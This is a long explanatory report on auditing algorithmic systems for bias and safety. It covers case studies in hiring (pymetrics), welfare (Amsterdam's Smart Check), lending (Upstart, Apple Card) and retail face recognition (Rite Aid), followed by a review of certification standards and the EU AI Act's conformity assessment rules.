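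Local Law 144 permits the kind of pooling that hid these gaps. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection says employers can share one audit even if they use the tool to hire for different types of position. A practical reason to allow this is that many positions attract too few applicants to test reliably on their own. An auditor needs about 270 applicants from each group to have an 80% chance of finding a significant difference between selection rates of 58% and 46%. Auditors could still report results for each position with enough applicants and pool only the rest, which is close to what Bommasani and colleagues recommend.

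### How solid the re-analysis is

With hundreds of positions to test, some will show significant gaps by chance, so Bommasani and colleagues used the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, a stricter test that aims to keep the expected share of false findings among the flagged positions to 5%, or about four of the 82. Without it, 136 positions would have counted as having adverse impact on Black applicants. The correction may still let through slightly too many false findings, because each group is compared with whichever group did best in that position, which makes chance gaps look larger. But if most of the findings were due to chance, Hispanic applicants, a group of similar size, should have had about as many as Black applicants, and they had only six.

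Missing data is a more serious weakness. About 60% of applicants had no recorded race, partly because employers decided whether pymetrics could ask, so the re-analysis has the same gap as many of the New York audits. Bommasani and colleagues expect they underestimated the problem, because they had to leave out positions with too little data. They probably did undercount the affected positions, but their percentages may not be too low, since applicants who state their race may do better or worse than those who don't. The range that Gerchick and colleagues calculate would be very wide here.

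The data also don't show how well anyone did the job. Under US law, a gap in recommendations can be enough to start an investigation, but it doesn't prove that an employer acted illegally. The employer could argue that the tool serves a business need, and Bommasani and colleagues could not tell whether a fairer model would have served it as well. They don't know what employers did with the recommendations, either. Some clients saw three or five grades instead of two. But positions received an average of 2,404 applications, so recruiters probably didn't look closely at many people the model had rejected.

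Pymetrics deserves credit for making the study possible. The data agreement gave it 30 days to review a draft and remove confidential information, but no veto. The company could also start fixing any problems before publication and have the paper describe those efforts. Bommasani and colleagues worry that their results will discourage other vendors from sharing data, and want legislators to consider requiring access for researchers. Employers in New York with low ratios already have a reason to withhold their audits, so relying on voluntary cooperation seems unlikely to work for long.

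### Rejection by every employer

Many employers used pymetrics, so its models could assess the same person several times. The company stored each applicant's game results and reused them for 330 days. One poor performance could therefore hurt an applicant's chances at several employers.

About 10% of the people who applied to four positions were recommended for none of them. The models rejected 42% of applications on average, so if four models with that rejection rate had judged people independently, only about 3% would have been rejected by all four. Bommasani and colleagues made a more careful comparison using each position's own rejection rate, and again found more people rejected everywhere than independent decisions would produce. Among those who applied to ten positions, 4% were rejected for all ten, but only 522 people applied to that many, so this is about 20 people.

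An audit of one employer's tool can't detect this, because the evidence is in other employers' records. It is less clear how much of it is the vendor's fault, since weak applicants would be rejected repeatedly under any system, including one with human recruiters. For comparison, Bommasani and colleagues used an experiment in which Patrick Kline and colleagues sent about 83,000 invented applications to 108 large US companies. Rejections by different companies were close to independent, but Kline and colleagues had designed the applications to be equally appealing, so the experiment included no weak applicants who would be rejected everywhere.

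A simulation gives better evidence that these people were not simply unemployable. Pymetrics ran 939 randomly chosen applicants through 495 of its models, and even the least successful person was recommended by 52 models. But when the simulated applicants applied only to jobs that attracted similar people, they needed 25 applications to bring the chance of rejection by every model below 0.1%, compared with ten if the models' decisions had been independent.

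## Investigations of credit, welfare and shop security systems

The pymetrics records covered 1,746 positions, enough to count how many had a problem. An investigation of one system can't produce such a count, but it can reconstruct, often from internal documents, what the developers tested, what they knew before launch, who objected and what the owner did next.

Such cases are a poor guide to how common a problem is, because journalists and regulators tend to pick systems that have drawn complaints, and owners who open their files voluntarily are probably more careful than most. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of a public employment agency, notes that there is much research on AI in employment and welfare but few independent evaluations of systems in use. Three of the four cases here, one in welfare and two in credit, are only borderline safety-critical. The fourth concerns shops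 whose staff searched customers or called the police on them.

### A welfare model designed to be fair

When someone applies for welfare in Amsterdam, a caseworker checks the application for irregularities and may pass it to investigators. The investigators can demand bank statements, summon the applicant or visit their home, and payments may be late during the investigation. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing. In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check, a risk model meant to take over the caseworker's initial check and reduce both the number of investigations and bias.

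According to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), which republishes reporting by MIT Technology Review and partners, Amsterdam trained its welfare model on 3,400 past investigations. The model used 15 characteristics, such as assets and earlier benefits, and left out sex, nationality and age. The city consulted academics, its data protection officer and the consulting firm Deloitte. A council of benefit recipients and advocates objected throughout and asked the city to stop.

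The investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports obtained the code and detailed results. The table, drawn from its report *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, shows how the first model treated two groups.

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
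| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The first three measures are worse for non-Dutch applicants and the last is worse for Dutch ones, so the fairness measures conflict. Before the pilot, the city chose the second measure because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. This is a reasonable choice for a system whose main harm is the investigation itself.

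### Reweighting and the pilot

To reduce the gap, the city reweighted its training data, so that some past cases counted for more and others for less. Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Reweighting is not Harmless*, give the standard formula. A case from group $s$ with outcome $c$ gets the weight

$$w = \frac{P(s)\,P(c)}{P(s \text{ and } c)}$$

Suppose the data contain 1,000 Western and 1,000 non-Western applicants, and investigators found errors in 40% of the Western applications and 60% of the non-Western ones. A Western applicant with errors gets a weight of 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.2 = 1.25, and a non-Western applicant with errors gets 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.3 = 0.83. For applicants without errors, the weights are reversed. Both groups then have a weighted error rate of 50%, so the model is less likely to associate characteristics typical of one group with errors. Amsterdam's weights followed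 the same pattern.

The city tested the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Investigators rechecked the flagged applications, with no consequences for the applicants. The reweighted model looked fair by nationality, and internal tests suggested it was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. In mid-2023 the city ran nearly 1,600 live applications through it. The table shows which group each process wrongly flagged more often.

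| | Caseworkers | First model | Reweighted model, before the pilot | Reweighted model, live pilot |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nationality | Dutch | Non-Dutch, by 30% | About equal | Dutch |
| Sex | Women | Men, by 14% | Men | Women, by 22% |

The first model had also wrongly flagged people with non-Western nationality almost twice as often as those with Western nationality. Reweighting nearly closed that gap but widened one between full-time parents and other applicants, which the city hadn't looked for. In the pilot, the model also flagged more people for investigation than caseworkers had, and was hardly any better at picking out those who should be investigated.

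### Why the results changed

The excess of investigations is the easier failure to explain. Lighthouse Reports suggests that the threshold, a score of 0.56, was too low. More than half of the cases in the training data had deserved investigation, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of the welfare population. The figures for the first model similarly imply that about 47% of the Dutch and 60% of the non-Dutch people in the data needed investigating. A higher threshold would have prevented much of the excess.

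Nobody has established why the bias changed direction. The training labels came from caseworkers, who may have judged some groups more harshly, and the city admitted that the label "investigation-worthy" was open to interpretation. A correction fitted to these labels could go too far when applied to live applicants if the two groups differed less in reality than in past investigations.

Ionescu and colleagues simulated health models, where a missed case means missed care, and showed that reweighting can shift errors between groups. When a minority group had more cases, reweighting raised its miss rate by 6 percentage points, and this increase accounted for about three quarters of the apparent gain in equality. Overall accuracy hardly changed. In a welfare check, a missed case instead spares someone an investigation, and the other group gets more of the flags. This would fit the pilot's results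 for nationality, but it does not obviously explain the switch from men to women, since the city had not reweighted by sex.

Chance may account for part of the switch. If the model had wrongly flagged 15% of 800 men and 18.3% of 800 women in the pilot, a relative difference of 22%, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 8% of the time. The evidence would be even weaker if wrong flags were rarer. The pilot's poor accuracy is therefore a stronger reason to call it a failure than the 22% difference.

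Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, stopped the project in November 2023 and later said it would have been very hard to justify continuing with a biased algorithm. The pilot's manager, Paul de Koning, had wanted to test it for about another 12 months. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, reasonably objected that the city was going back to caseworkers even though its own analysis had found their decisions to be biased. The Pulitzer Center reports that the city promised to study the caseworkers' bias but has postponed the study several times.

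Privacy law limited the investigation by barring the city from sharing individual records, so the journalists sent the city their tests and received totals. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* describes this arrangement as a first. The city also could not fully reproduce its own earlier results, although the differences did not change the conclusions.

The Dutch government's public Algorithm Register still shows Smart Check's older, more favourable results from before the pilot. The entry, *Researchworthiness*, last changed in September 2025, lists the model as out of use but retains the claims that it treats groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics and selects cases better than staff do.

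### Upstart and its monitor

Upstart's lending platform uses machine learning to approve and price consumer loans, based partly on applicants' education. In February 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center, a campaign group, argued that using education data made loans more expensive for people who had attended colleges serving mainly Black or Hispanic students. Upstart disputed the analysis. That December, Upstart, the Center and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund appointed the civil rights law firm Relman Colfax as an independent monitor, with access to the model and its data.

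The monitor compared approval rates using the impact ratio and called for further work when the ratio fell below 0.90, a stricter limit than the four-fifths rule. Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2022) reports that only the ratio for Black applicants fell below 0.90, in data from early 2021 and again in early 2022. The monitor found no sign that any single input was standing in for race or sex. But a machine learning model can combine harmless-looking inputs into a stand-in for either, and the monitor's method couldn't detect that.

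As in hiring, a low ratio does not by itself break US law, and the lender can cite a legitimate business need, such as predicting who will repay. The model may still be unlawful if another model would serve that need about as well with a smaller disparity (a "less discriminatory alternative").

To look for a less discriminatory model, the monitor's team tried many combinations of Upstart's inputs and adjusted the settings that control training. They calculated each resulting model's prediction error and disparity, and ruled out any model that created a substantial new disparity for another protected group. They found one that would probably have been viable, but Upstart had by then updated its own model. The monitor therefore recommended that Upstart repeat the search at each update and adopt a suitable alternative if it found one.

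All these models learned only from people Upstart had already lent to. If an earlier version wrongly rejected good borrowers, they would have no repayment records, so neither Upstart's model nor the alternative could learn to correct the mistake.

### How much accuracy to give up

Developers choose the model that scores best on their accuracy measure, so an alternative usually scores a little worse. The monitor and Upstart could not agree on how much loss of accuracy was acceptable.

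The monitor and Upstart both used cross-validation. In this method, the developer splits the data into parts called folds, trains the model on all but one, and tests it on the one left out, repeating this until every fold has been used for testing. With five folds, the average error of Upstart's model had a standard error of 10 points on the company's own scale. The monitor considered an alternative model viable if its average error was within 10 points of the existing model's. Upstart instead compared the two models on each fold to see whether one was consistently worse.

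A made-up example shows how both sides can look at the same results and disagree:

| | Fold 1 | Fold 2 | Fold 3 | Fold 4 | Fold 5 | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Existing model's error | 970 | 990 | 1,000 | 1,010 | 1,030 | 1,000 |
| Alternative's error | 976 | 995 | 1,007 | 1,016 | 1,036 | 1,006 |
| Difference | 6 | 5 | 7 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

The existing model's average has a standard error of 10, so the monitor would accept any average up to 1,010, and the alternative passes. But most of that uncertainty arises because some folds are harder than others for both models. Upstart's method removes this variation by subtracting one model's result from the other's on each fold. The average difference is 6, with a standard error of 0.3, so by this method the alternative is clearly less accurate.

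Upstart's method is better for testing whether two models differ. The monitor was asking whether the difference would matter once the model was in use, and had some evidence that it might not. In one experiment, an alternative model was 8.9 points worse than a baseline model on held-out loans from the same years as the training data, but only 0.4 points worse on loans from the following quarter, where it did better in two of five subsets. This is weak evidence at best, because the experiment used a simplified version of Upstart's model and the alternative's inputs were chosen partly using data from the later period.

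The monitor's 10-point margin is also hard to defend as a measure of how large a loss a lender can accept, because it depends on the test design. With 15 folds instead of five, it would shrink to about 5 points. Upstart also normally wants an improvement of at least one point before it updates a model, so it has reason to care about a nine-point loss, even though that falls within the margin. A margin in money would be more convincing. The monitor did estimate business effects, and found direct gains for Upstart but possible costs to the lenders and investors who fund its loans.

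Upstart's position also has a serious weakness. If an alternative must match the existing model exactly, a company can search for alternatives at every update and almost never adopt one. The monitor, Relman Colfax, warned in *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network’s Lending Model* (2024) that even an elaborate testing procedure could then become "window-dressing". Courts have not settled how closely an alternative must match the existing model, and the monitor conceded that a judge might side with Upstart.

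The company adopted nearly all the other recommendations, including the 0.90 limit and better testing before each update. It told National Mortgage News, in *Upstart says it's improving AI models after report finds race approval disparities*, that lower approval rates for Black applicants were an industry-wide problem rooted in decades of racial inequality. It also developed its own search method, which it said could reduce disparities substantially. The monitor did not validate that claim, according to a joint statement on Upstart's website. Upstart planned to use the new method mainly when the impact ratio fell below 0.80.

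The monitorship ended in March 2024 with the disagreement unresolved. In November 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the main US regulator of consumer lending, proposed that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act no longer cover practices that disadvantage a group without intent to discriminate. Under that change, the Act would give lenders little reason to look for a less discriminatory alternative.

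### Face recognition at Rite Aid

The pharmacy chain Rite Aid used face recognition to spot suspected shoplifters in hundreds of its shops between 2012 and 2020. Cameras compared customers' faces with a database of people the company suspected of earlier wrongdoing, and employees received an alert when a face matched. For most people in the database, the instruction was "Approach and Identify". Manatt's *FTC Bans Rite Aid From Using AI Facial Recognition* explains that employees were to ask the person to leave and to call the police if the person refused.

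In December 2023, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, alleged in a complaint that Rite Aid had not assessed the accuracy of its facial recognition software before installing it and had not regularly tested it afterwards. The case is not evidence that audits fail, because no auditor had wrongly passed the system.

According to the complaint, employees acting on false matches followed customers around shops, searched them, ordered them out and called the police on them. Retail Dive reports that some accused customers of theft in front of friends or family. Fox Business' *FTC bans Rite Aid's use of AI facial recognition* reports thousands of false matches. Some involved people the company had added to the database because of incidents thousands of miles away, and the software flagged the same person at dozens of shops.

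Arithmetic shows how a seemingly accurate system can do this. Suppose it wrongly matches two random faces only once in a million comparisons. If the database holds 10,000 people, the software compares each customer with all of them, and the chance of at least one false match is

$$1 - (1 - 0.000001)^{10{,}000} \approx 1\%$$

A shop with 1,000 customers a day would get about ten false alerts. If two of those customers were in the database and the software recognised both, only one alert in six would be right. A shop manager could learn little about how many alerts would be right from a vendor's figure for single comparisons. Rite Aid didn't have even that assurance, because its vendors disclaimed the accuracy of their matches.

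Rite Aid also made errors more likely. The FTC alleged that the company regularly broke its own rules by adding blurry pictures taken in poor light, and that its training materials barely mentioned false matches. A later version of the software let employees report bad matches, and Rite Aid told them to, but the FTC said the company never made sure they did. Its records therefore couldn't have given a reliable error rate.

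Rite Aid's facial recognition system produced false matches more often at shops in areas where Black or Asian residents were the largest group. The company had also installed the system disproportionately in areas where white people were not the largest group, according to EPIC's *FTC Targets Rite Aid’s Discriminatory Use of Facial Recognition, Imposes 5-Year Moratorium*. These effects multiply, so if residents of one area were twice as likely to shop under the cameras, and each visit were twice as likely to cause a false match, they would face four times the risk. But figures by shop aren't enough to work out the error rate for each race, because lighting, cameras and staff also differ between shops.

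Rite Aid settled, so no court tested the allegations. The company said it fundamentally disagreed with them and had only run a pilot in a limited number of shops, which ended before the FTC's inquiry began. It agreed not to use face recognition for five years. Inside Privacy's *Rite Aid Settles FTC Allegations Regarding Use of Facial Recognition Technology* adds that Rite Aid must set up a monitoring programme if it later wants to use such systems for certain purposes.

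The order would require Rite Aid to test a new system before installing it and at least once a year afterwards, in conditions close to those in its shops. In these tests, the company would have to check whether errors differed by characteristics such as race, sex and age, and it would have to stop using any system whose risks it couldn't control. These duties are stricter than New York's for hiring tools, where an employer can keep using a tool after publishing a bad result. They will probably never be put into practice at Rite Aid, which went bankrupt for a second time and closed its last shops in October 2025.

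### The Apple Card inquiry

In November 2019 the software developer David Heinemeier Hansson complained on Twitter that the Apple Card, then three months old, had given him 20 times his wife's credit limit, although they filed joint tax returns. Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak described a similar gap. Goldman Sachs, which issued the card and made the credit decisions, replied that it did not consider sex. That was a weak defence, because a system can disadvantage a group without using the attribute that defines it, as Amsterdam's Smart Check welfare system did with nationality.

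The New York State Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks in the state, published its *Report on Apple Card Investigation* in March 2021. The department had the bank's policies and internal records, interviews, and underwriting data on nearly 400,000 New York applicants from the card's launch until the first complaints. This was far better evidence than the people who complained had. The department found no unlawful discrimination, either intentional or through a rule that disadvantaged women without a good business reason. Men and women with similar credit characteristics generally got similar results.

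The Department also followed up individual complaints. In each case, the bank could cite lawful reasons for its decision, such as credit scores, debts, income or missed payments. Spouses who share their money can have very different credit histories, for instance if one has mostly used cards in the other's name. The Department still criticised the bank's customer service and its failure to explain decisions clearly, which had contributed to suspicions that puzzling credit limits were sexist.

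There were enough applicants to detect even a small gap in approval rates. If half had been women and half of each sex had been approved, a simple comparison would have had an 80% chance of detecting a gap of less than half a percentage point. The finding is therefore strong evidence against a large bias among comparable New York applicants in those first months, and much stronger evidence than a few striking anecdotes.

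Comparing only similar applicants can miss a gap between groups. Suppose a bank gives everyone with a strong credit file a limit of $10,000 and everyone else $2,000, and that 60% of men and 40% of women have strong files. The average limit is $6,800 for men and $5,200 for women, but a comparison of men and women with similar files would find no gap. Upstart's monitor deliberately did not adjust for such differences at the first stage, reasoning that even a legitimate criterion might have a less discriminatory replacement. The two inquiries measured different things, so their findings do not show that Goldman Sachs's model was fairer than Upstart's.

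The finding also does not cover other states, later versions of the model or a future issuer. The change of issuer matters now because Apple announced in January 2026 that JPMorgan Chase would take over the Apple Card in about two years.

### What each case still needs

The four systems were in very different states when their investigations ended, and the most useful next test would differ for each.

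| State of the evidence | System | Most useful next test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Not tested | Rite Aid's face recognition | False alerts per 1,000 customers in each shop, with a check of every alert |
| Tested under other conditions | Smart Check | A trial on current applications without consequences for applicants, large enough to compare groups |
| Tested but disputed | Upstart's lending model | The existing model and the alternative compared on several later years of loans, with losses in money |
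| Cleared | Apple Card, New York applicants in 2019 | A search for a less discriminatory alternative, repeated for the new issuer's model |

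## How organisations are certified, and who the auditors are

Any of these tests would measure one version of one system. Rite Aid's settlement also covers the time between tests, when someone at the company has to schedule the next one, read the result and have the power to switch the cameras off. Organisational assurance is an attempt to check these arrangements from outside, which an auditor who sees only the system's outputs can't do.

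### From the first meeting to the opinion

Suppose the maker of the heart watch hires a firm to review how it handles complaints about missed warnings. They first agree on the scope, which might be all complaints worldwide or only those that reach head office. They also agree on the criteria, which might come from a published standard, a law or the maker's own policies. In this example, the criterion is the maker's policy that an engineer must look at every complaint within a week. The reviewers give no opinion on anything outside the scope, so a narrow scope can keep the worst problems out of the report even if nobody lies.

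The reviewers then read the policy and ask whether it would meet the criteria if everyone followed it. Next they interview the people who do the work, separately if possible, because a manager and a call-centre worker may describe different procedures. They also draw a sample of complaints and look for evidence that an engineer saw each one in time. The maker can explain any that look late before the reviewers issue their opinion.

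How much the sample can show depends on its size. If a share $d$ of complaints never reached an engineer, the chance that a random sample of $n$ complaints contains none of these failures is about

$$(1-d)^n$$

The last column of the table gives the failure rate at which a clean sample would still turn up 5% of the time.

| Complaints sampled | Chance of a clean sample if 10% failed | Highest failure rate compatible with a clean sample |
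| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 35% | 26% |
| 25 | 7% | 11% |
| 60 | 0.2% | 5% |

So ten clean records are compatible with a quarter of all complaints getting no follow-up. Reviewers can also sample only logged complaints, so if call-centre staff never record the awkward ones, a sample of any size will look fine.

### Limited and reasonable assurance

Accountants offer two levels of assurance, both defined in ISAE 3000, their main international standard for assurance on anything other than past financial information. For reasonable assurance, they do enough work to make a wrong conclusion unlikely, and they state the conclusion positively, for example that in their opinion the maker followed its complaints policy in all material respects. For limited assurance, they do less work, often mainly interviews and comparisons of figures, and they state the conclusion negatively, for example that nothing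 came to their attention to suggest that the maker had not followed the policy. American accountants call the first kind of engagement an examination and the second a review.

The standard doesn't fix sample sizes, but the table illustrates the difference. "Nothing came to our attention" is a weak statement after checking ten records and a fairly strong one after checking 60. Someone who sees only the word "assured" in an advertisement can't tell which kind of opinion the company bought. The reviewers also use their own judgment to decide which failures are "material", meaning serious enough to mention in the opinion.

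Both kinds of opinion apply only to what the criteria cover. An auditor can give reasonable assurance that engineers read the complaints without giving any assurance about the watch's miss rate.

### ISO certificates

In December 2023, ISO and the IEC, its counterpart for electrical standards, published ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for AI management systems. These are the policies, roles and routines an organisation uses to set goals for its AI and check whether it meets them. To conform, an organisation must assess the risks of its AI systems and their possible effects on people, assign responsibilities, audit itself and correct the problems it finds. An annex lists 38 controls, and the organisation can leave out any it can justify as unnecessary.

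One of the controls in ISO/IEC 42001 requires the organisation to define and document how it verifies its AI systems, using criteria it chooses itself. The standard sets no maximum miss rate and no maximum gap between groups, which is understandable because it has to cover both heart monitors and film recommendation systems.

Certification follows the usual pattern for management systems. The certifier first reviews the documents, then visits to check whether staff work as the documents describe. It returns at least once a year for a smaller check and repeats the full audit after three years. The certifier doesn't have to run the client's model at any point.

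ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, adds AI-specific requirements, such as what an audit team must know, to the general rules for bodies that certify management systems. Under those general rules, a certifier that has advised a client on its management system normally has to wait two years before certifying that system. These requirements make certificates more trustworthy as evidence about the organisation, but ISO/IEC 42006 doesn't require anyone to test a client's model.

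### A good file and a bad product

The maker could earn such a certificate despite the watch's 30% miss rate in group B. Suppose its test plan sets a pass mark of 94% accuracy and asks for results by group "for information", and the watch scores 94.1%. A manager reads the figures for group B, writes down why the company accepts the risk, and signs before release. An auditor who sampled this release would find that the file was complete and the company had followed its procedure, so the certificate would be correct. A good auditor might ask how accepting a 30% miss rate fits the company's risk policy, which the company wrote itself.

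The German certifier TÜV Rheinland approved the quality system of Poly Implant Prothèse, a French maker of breast implants, under EU rules for medical devices. It visited the company eight times between 1998 and 2008, always with advance notice, and never examined the implants or the company's purchase records. In 2010 the French authorities found that the company had been filling implants with cheap industrial silicone. In *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland* (2017), the EU's Court of Justice held that certifiers had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or examine business records, although they had to act on evidence that a device might not comply.

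That case involved fraud, whereas the hypothetical watchmaker is honest, but in both cases the reviewers could do what the rules required without measuring the product. The EU's later Medical Device Regulation closed much of this gap by requiring surprise audits in which the certifier also tests a sample of devices. Certifiers of AI management systems could do the same with a sample of models. This would cost more, and someone would have to decide what counts as failing. But it's hard to see another way to make the certificate informative about the product.

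### Safety cases

A safety case, unlike a description of procedures, makes a claim about the product that evidence can contradict. ISO/IEC/IEEE 15026-2 requires such a case to include a top-level claim, an argument supporting it, evidence, and the underlying assumptions. For the watch, the top-level claim might be that it is safe enough to warn adults who are sitting still. One step in the argument might be that it misses no more than 15% of ill wearers in any group, with the test results as evidence and a tight strap as an assumption. Any competent reader would notice that the 30% miss rate contradicts that step.

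But the maker could leave that step out. ISO/IEC/IEEE 15026-2 requires the parts to be present and connected, but it doesn't require the evidence to be good or an outsider to test anything.

UL 4600, a US standard first published in 2020 for autonomous products such as driverless cars, is more demanding about what a safety case must contain. It lists hundreds of topics, from sensor faults to unusual pedestrians, that the developer must address in the safety case or justify leaving out. The developer must also track measures of safety after release and revise the case if they contradict it. An assessor independent of the development team must examine the case. However, UL 4600 sets no pass mark for driving and does not require a road test by an outsider, so an assessor may work entirely from the developer's evidence. Outside audits also vary in what they cover. The robotaxi operator Waymo,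 for example, has commissioned audits of its safety case programme and of its remote assistance.

### Who checks conformity with the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires the maker of a high-risk system (the "provider") to complete a conformity assessment before selling it. For most stand-alone systems, the maker does this assessment itself. Article 43, as reproduced by SpringLex (2024), prescribes self-assessment for points 2 to 8 of the Act's list of high-risk uses. Those points include hiring, credit scoring and decisions about welfare benefits, so a new system like those of pymetrics, Upstart or Amsterdam would normally need no outside check. The maker verifies its own quality management system and technical documentation, and confirms that it developed the system as documented.

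Point 1 covers biometrics, including some uses of face recognition. The maker can assess its own system only if it has applied harmonised standards, or official substitutes for them, that cover the requirements. Harmonised standards are European standards that the European Commission has requested, and a system that conforms to them counts as meeting the corresponding legal requirements. A maker that hasn't applied such standards or substitutes needs a notified body, an organisation that a national authority has approved to carry out assessments. The notified body reviews the quality management system and the documentation, and if it isn't satisfied with the maker's tests, it has to run suitable tests of its own. Of the procedures in this section, this comes closest to requiring an outsider to test a model.

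The independence rules for notified bodies are fairly strict. Under the consolidated text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a notified body must be independent of the maker, the maker's competitors and anyone else with an economic interest in the system. The body and its assessors may not help design or market high-risk AI, or do consultancy work that conflicts with their judgement. The Act also requires public bodies, and companies that use AI for credit scoring, to write an assessment of the effects on people's rights before they first use a high-risk system. They must send the results to the authorities. A welfare office like Amsterdam's would have to name the groups its model might harm, but it could complete the assessment without measuring the model's error rates.

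Products with their own safety laws follow a third route. A medical device goes through the assessment in medical device law, with the AI Act's requirements added. Cars and aircraft are on a separate list, for which the Act leaves the detailed requirements to sector law, so emergency braking won't go through an AI Act conformity assessment. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* explains that machinery has moved to that list too.

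| Instrument | What the reviewer examines | Must an outsider test the model's outputs? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | The organisation's AI management system | No |
| ISO/IEC 42006 | The certifier | No |
| ISO/IEC/IEEE 15026-2 | The structure of a safety case | No |
| UL 4600 | A safety case and its evidence | No, but an independent assessor must examine the case |
| EU self-assessment | The maker's own system and documents | No |
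| EU notified body | Quality management system and documents | Only if the maker's own tests are unsatisfactory |

### Dates and standards that slipped

Few of the EU's duties for high-risk AI apply yet. The original date for stand-alone systems was 2 August 2026, but an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 moved it to 2 December 2027, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. For AI inside regulated products, the date is now 2 August 2028.

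Missing standards were one of the main reasons. The October 2026 update of European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) reports that Europe's standards bodies missed a deadline in April 2025 and an extended one that August. The first harmonised standard for high-risk AI, which covers quality management in organisations that supply AI, came out in October 2026. The others were still in development. Makers can therefore look up how to organise their testing, but not yet how accurate or robust their systems have to be.

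*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), the amending law, also narrows the definition of a safety component, one of the things that can make AI in a product high-risk. The AI must now be intended to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property, and the maker determines what it is intended for. AI meant only for convenience or user assistance doesn't count. That exclusion makes sense for a washing machine that selects the best programme, but relying on the maker's stated purpose is also the weakness of the US exemption for "wellness" oximeters.

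Another amendment should help auditors. The AI Act already let makers of high-risk systems process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, to find and correct bias, under strict safeguards. The amending law extends this permission to organisations that use such systems and to makers and users of other AI. They still have to get the data, but they can less easily cite privacy law as a reason not to check for bias.

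### What a process review can catch

A test of outputs would have missed some of the worst failures in the earlier cases. At Rite Aid, an outside tester with a set of photographs could have measured how often the software matched the wrong face. But finding out whether anyone at head office made sure employees reported false matches would have required asking for those reports.

Software updates are another example. If the watch's maker updates it monthly, a yearly technical audit covers one version in twelve. A process reviewer can check whether the maker repeated its tests, by group, on the other eleven, and whether anyone had the authority to stop a release. Responsibility also matters for products that don't change. Many organisations kept using Epic's original sepsis model after the better one came out. Some may have had good reasons, but a reviewer could at least ask who decided to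 keep it.

Some failures are too rare for any affordable test to find reliably. If a product fails dangerously once in a million uses, a test of 10,000 uses has a 99% chance of finding nothing. The company's best protection is then to hear about the first few cases quickly and act on them, which depends on how it is organised.

So assurance does a job that technical audits can't, but nobody has shown how much safer it makes products. Kim and colleagues had to assume that it makes them safer. Good incident handling must prevent some injuries, but a buyer choosing between a certified watch and an uncertified one with a published miss rate of 8% in every group should take the uncertified one.

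### How people read a certificate

Most people don't know the difference between certifying a company and certifying its product, and companies have little reason to explain it. ICLR Blogposts' *Fairness Audits as Theater*, an opinion piece, argues that people treat a system as "certified" fair after an audit, and that this makes further scrutiny less likely. It gives no data on how people respond to audits, but the New York vendor that advertised its bias audit as proof of freedom from "any biases" did treat an audit as a certificate of fairness.

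To prevent this confusion, ISO's general rules for certifiers forbid a company to put a management system certifier's mark on a product or its packaging, or to use it in any way that suggests the product itself conforms. Website claims about a company's "ISO-certified AI" are harder to police.

The EU's system adds to the problem because its mark does go on the product. Under the AI Act, a maker adds the CE mark once it has finished its conformity assessment, even if no outside body took part. If a notified body was involved, its four-digit identification number follows the mark. That number is the only visible difference between a system that an independent body has assessed and one that only its maker has approved, and few consumers will know to look for it.

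The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, made a more basic criticism in about 2023. It argued that audits and impact assessments are mostly procedural, because they require companies to inspect and document rather than forbidding anything, and companies can absorb the work as a business expense. It contrasted them with regulators' investigations, which test whether a company has broken a defined standard. The criticism fits ISO/IEC 42001 but is less fair to audits in general, since a technical audit can apply a firm limit once somebody sets one, as the FDA has long done for pulse oximeters.

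### What auditors say about their work

According to the AI Now Institute, researchers who study algorithm audits often sort auditors into three kinds. First-party auditors work for the company, second-party auditors have a contract with it, and third-party auditors, such as journalists and academics, have no contract. Certifiers use these terms differently. ISO counts a certifier as a third party even though the client pays it, so a "third-party certified" company may have been audited by a firm that researchers would call second-party.

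*Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022), by Sasha Costanza-Chock, Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Joy Buolamwini, is the broadest survey of the field. It is now dated, because it came out before ISO/IEC 42001 and before New York City began enforcing its law on hiring tools. The researchers listed 438 people and 189 organisations that did algorithm audits or closely related work, received 152 responses to an anonymous survey, and interviewed ten industry leaders. They recommended compulsory independent audits against clear standards, with the main findings disclosed. They also recommended a standard way to report harm, a role for the people most at risk, and possibly accreditation for auditors.

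About two thirds of the people on the list did not reply, even if each answer came from a different person on it. The survey was anonymous, so nobody can say how they differed from those who did. Many auditors would earn more if audits were compulsory, so their support is weak evidence that compulsory audits work. Their complaints about vague standards deserve more weight, because vague standards make it easier for auditors to please their clients.

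Newer studies are smaller and rely on interviews. Daniel Schiff, Stephanie Kelley and Javier Camacho Ibáñez interviewed 34 people in seven countries for *The emergence of artificial intelligence ethics auditing* (2024). The audits the interviewees described went through the same stages as financial audits but rarely ended in a report to outsiders and lacked good measures of success. Auditors struggled with poor data systems and had to guess what regulations and standards meant.

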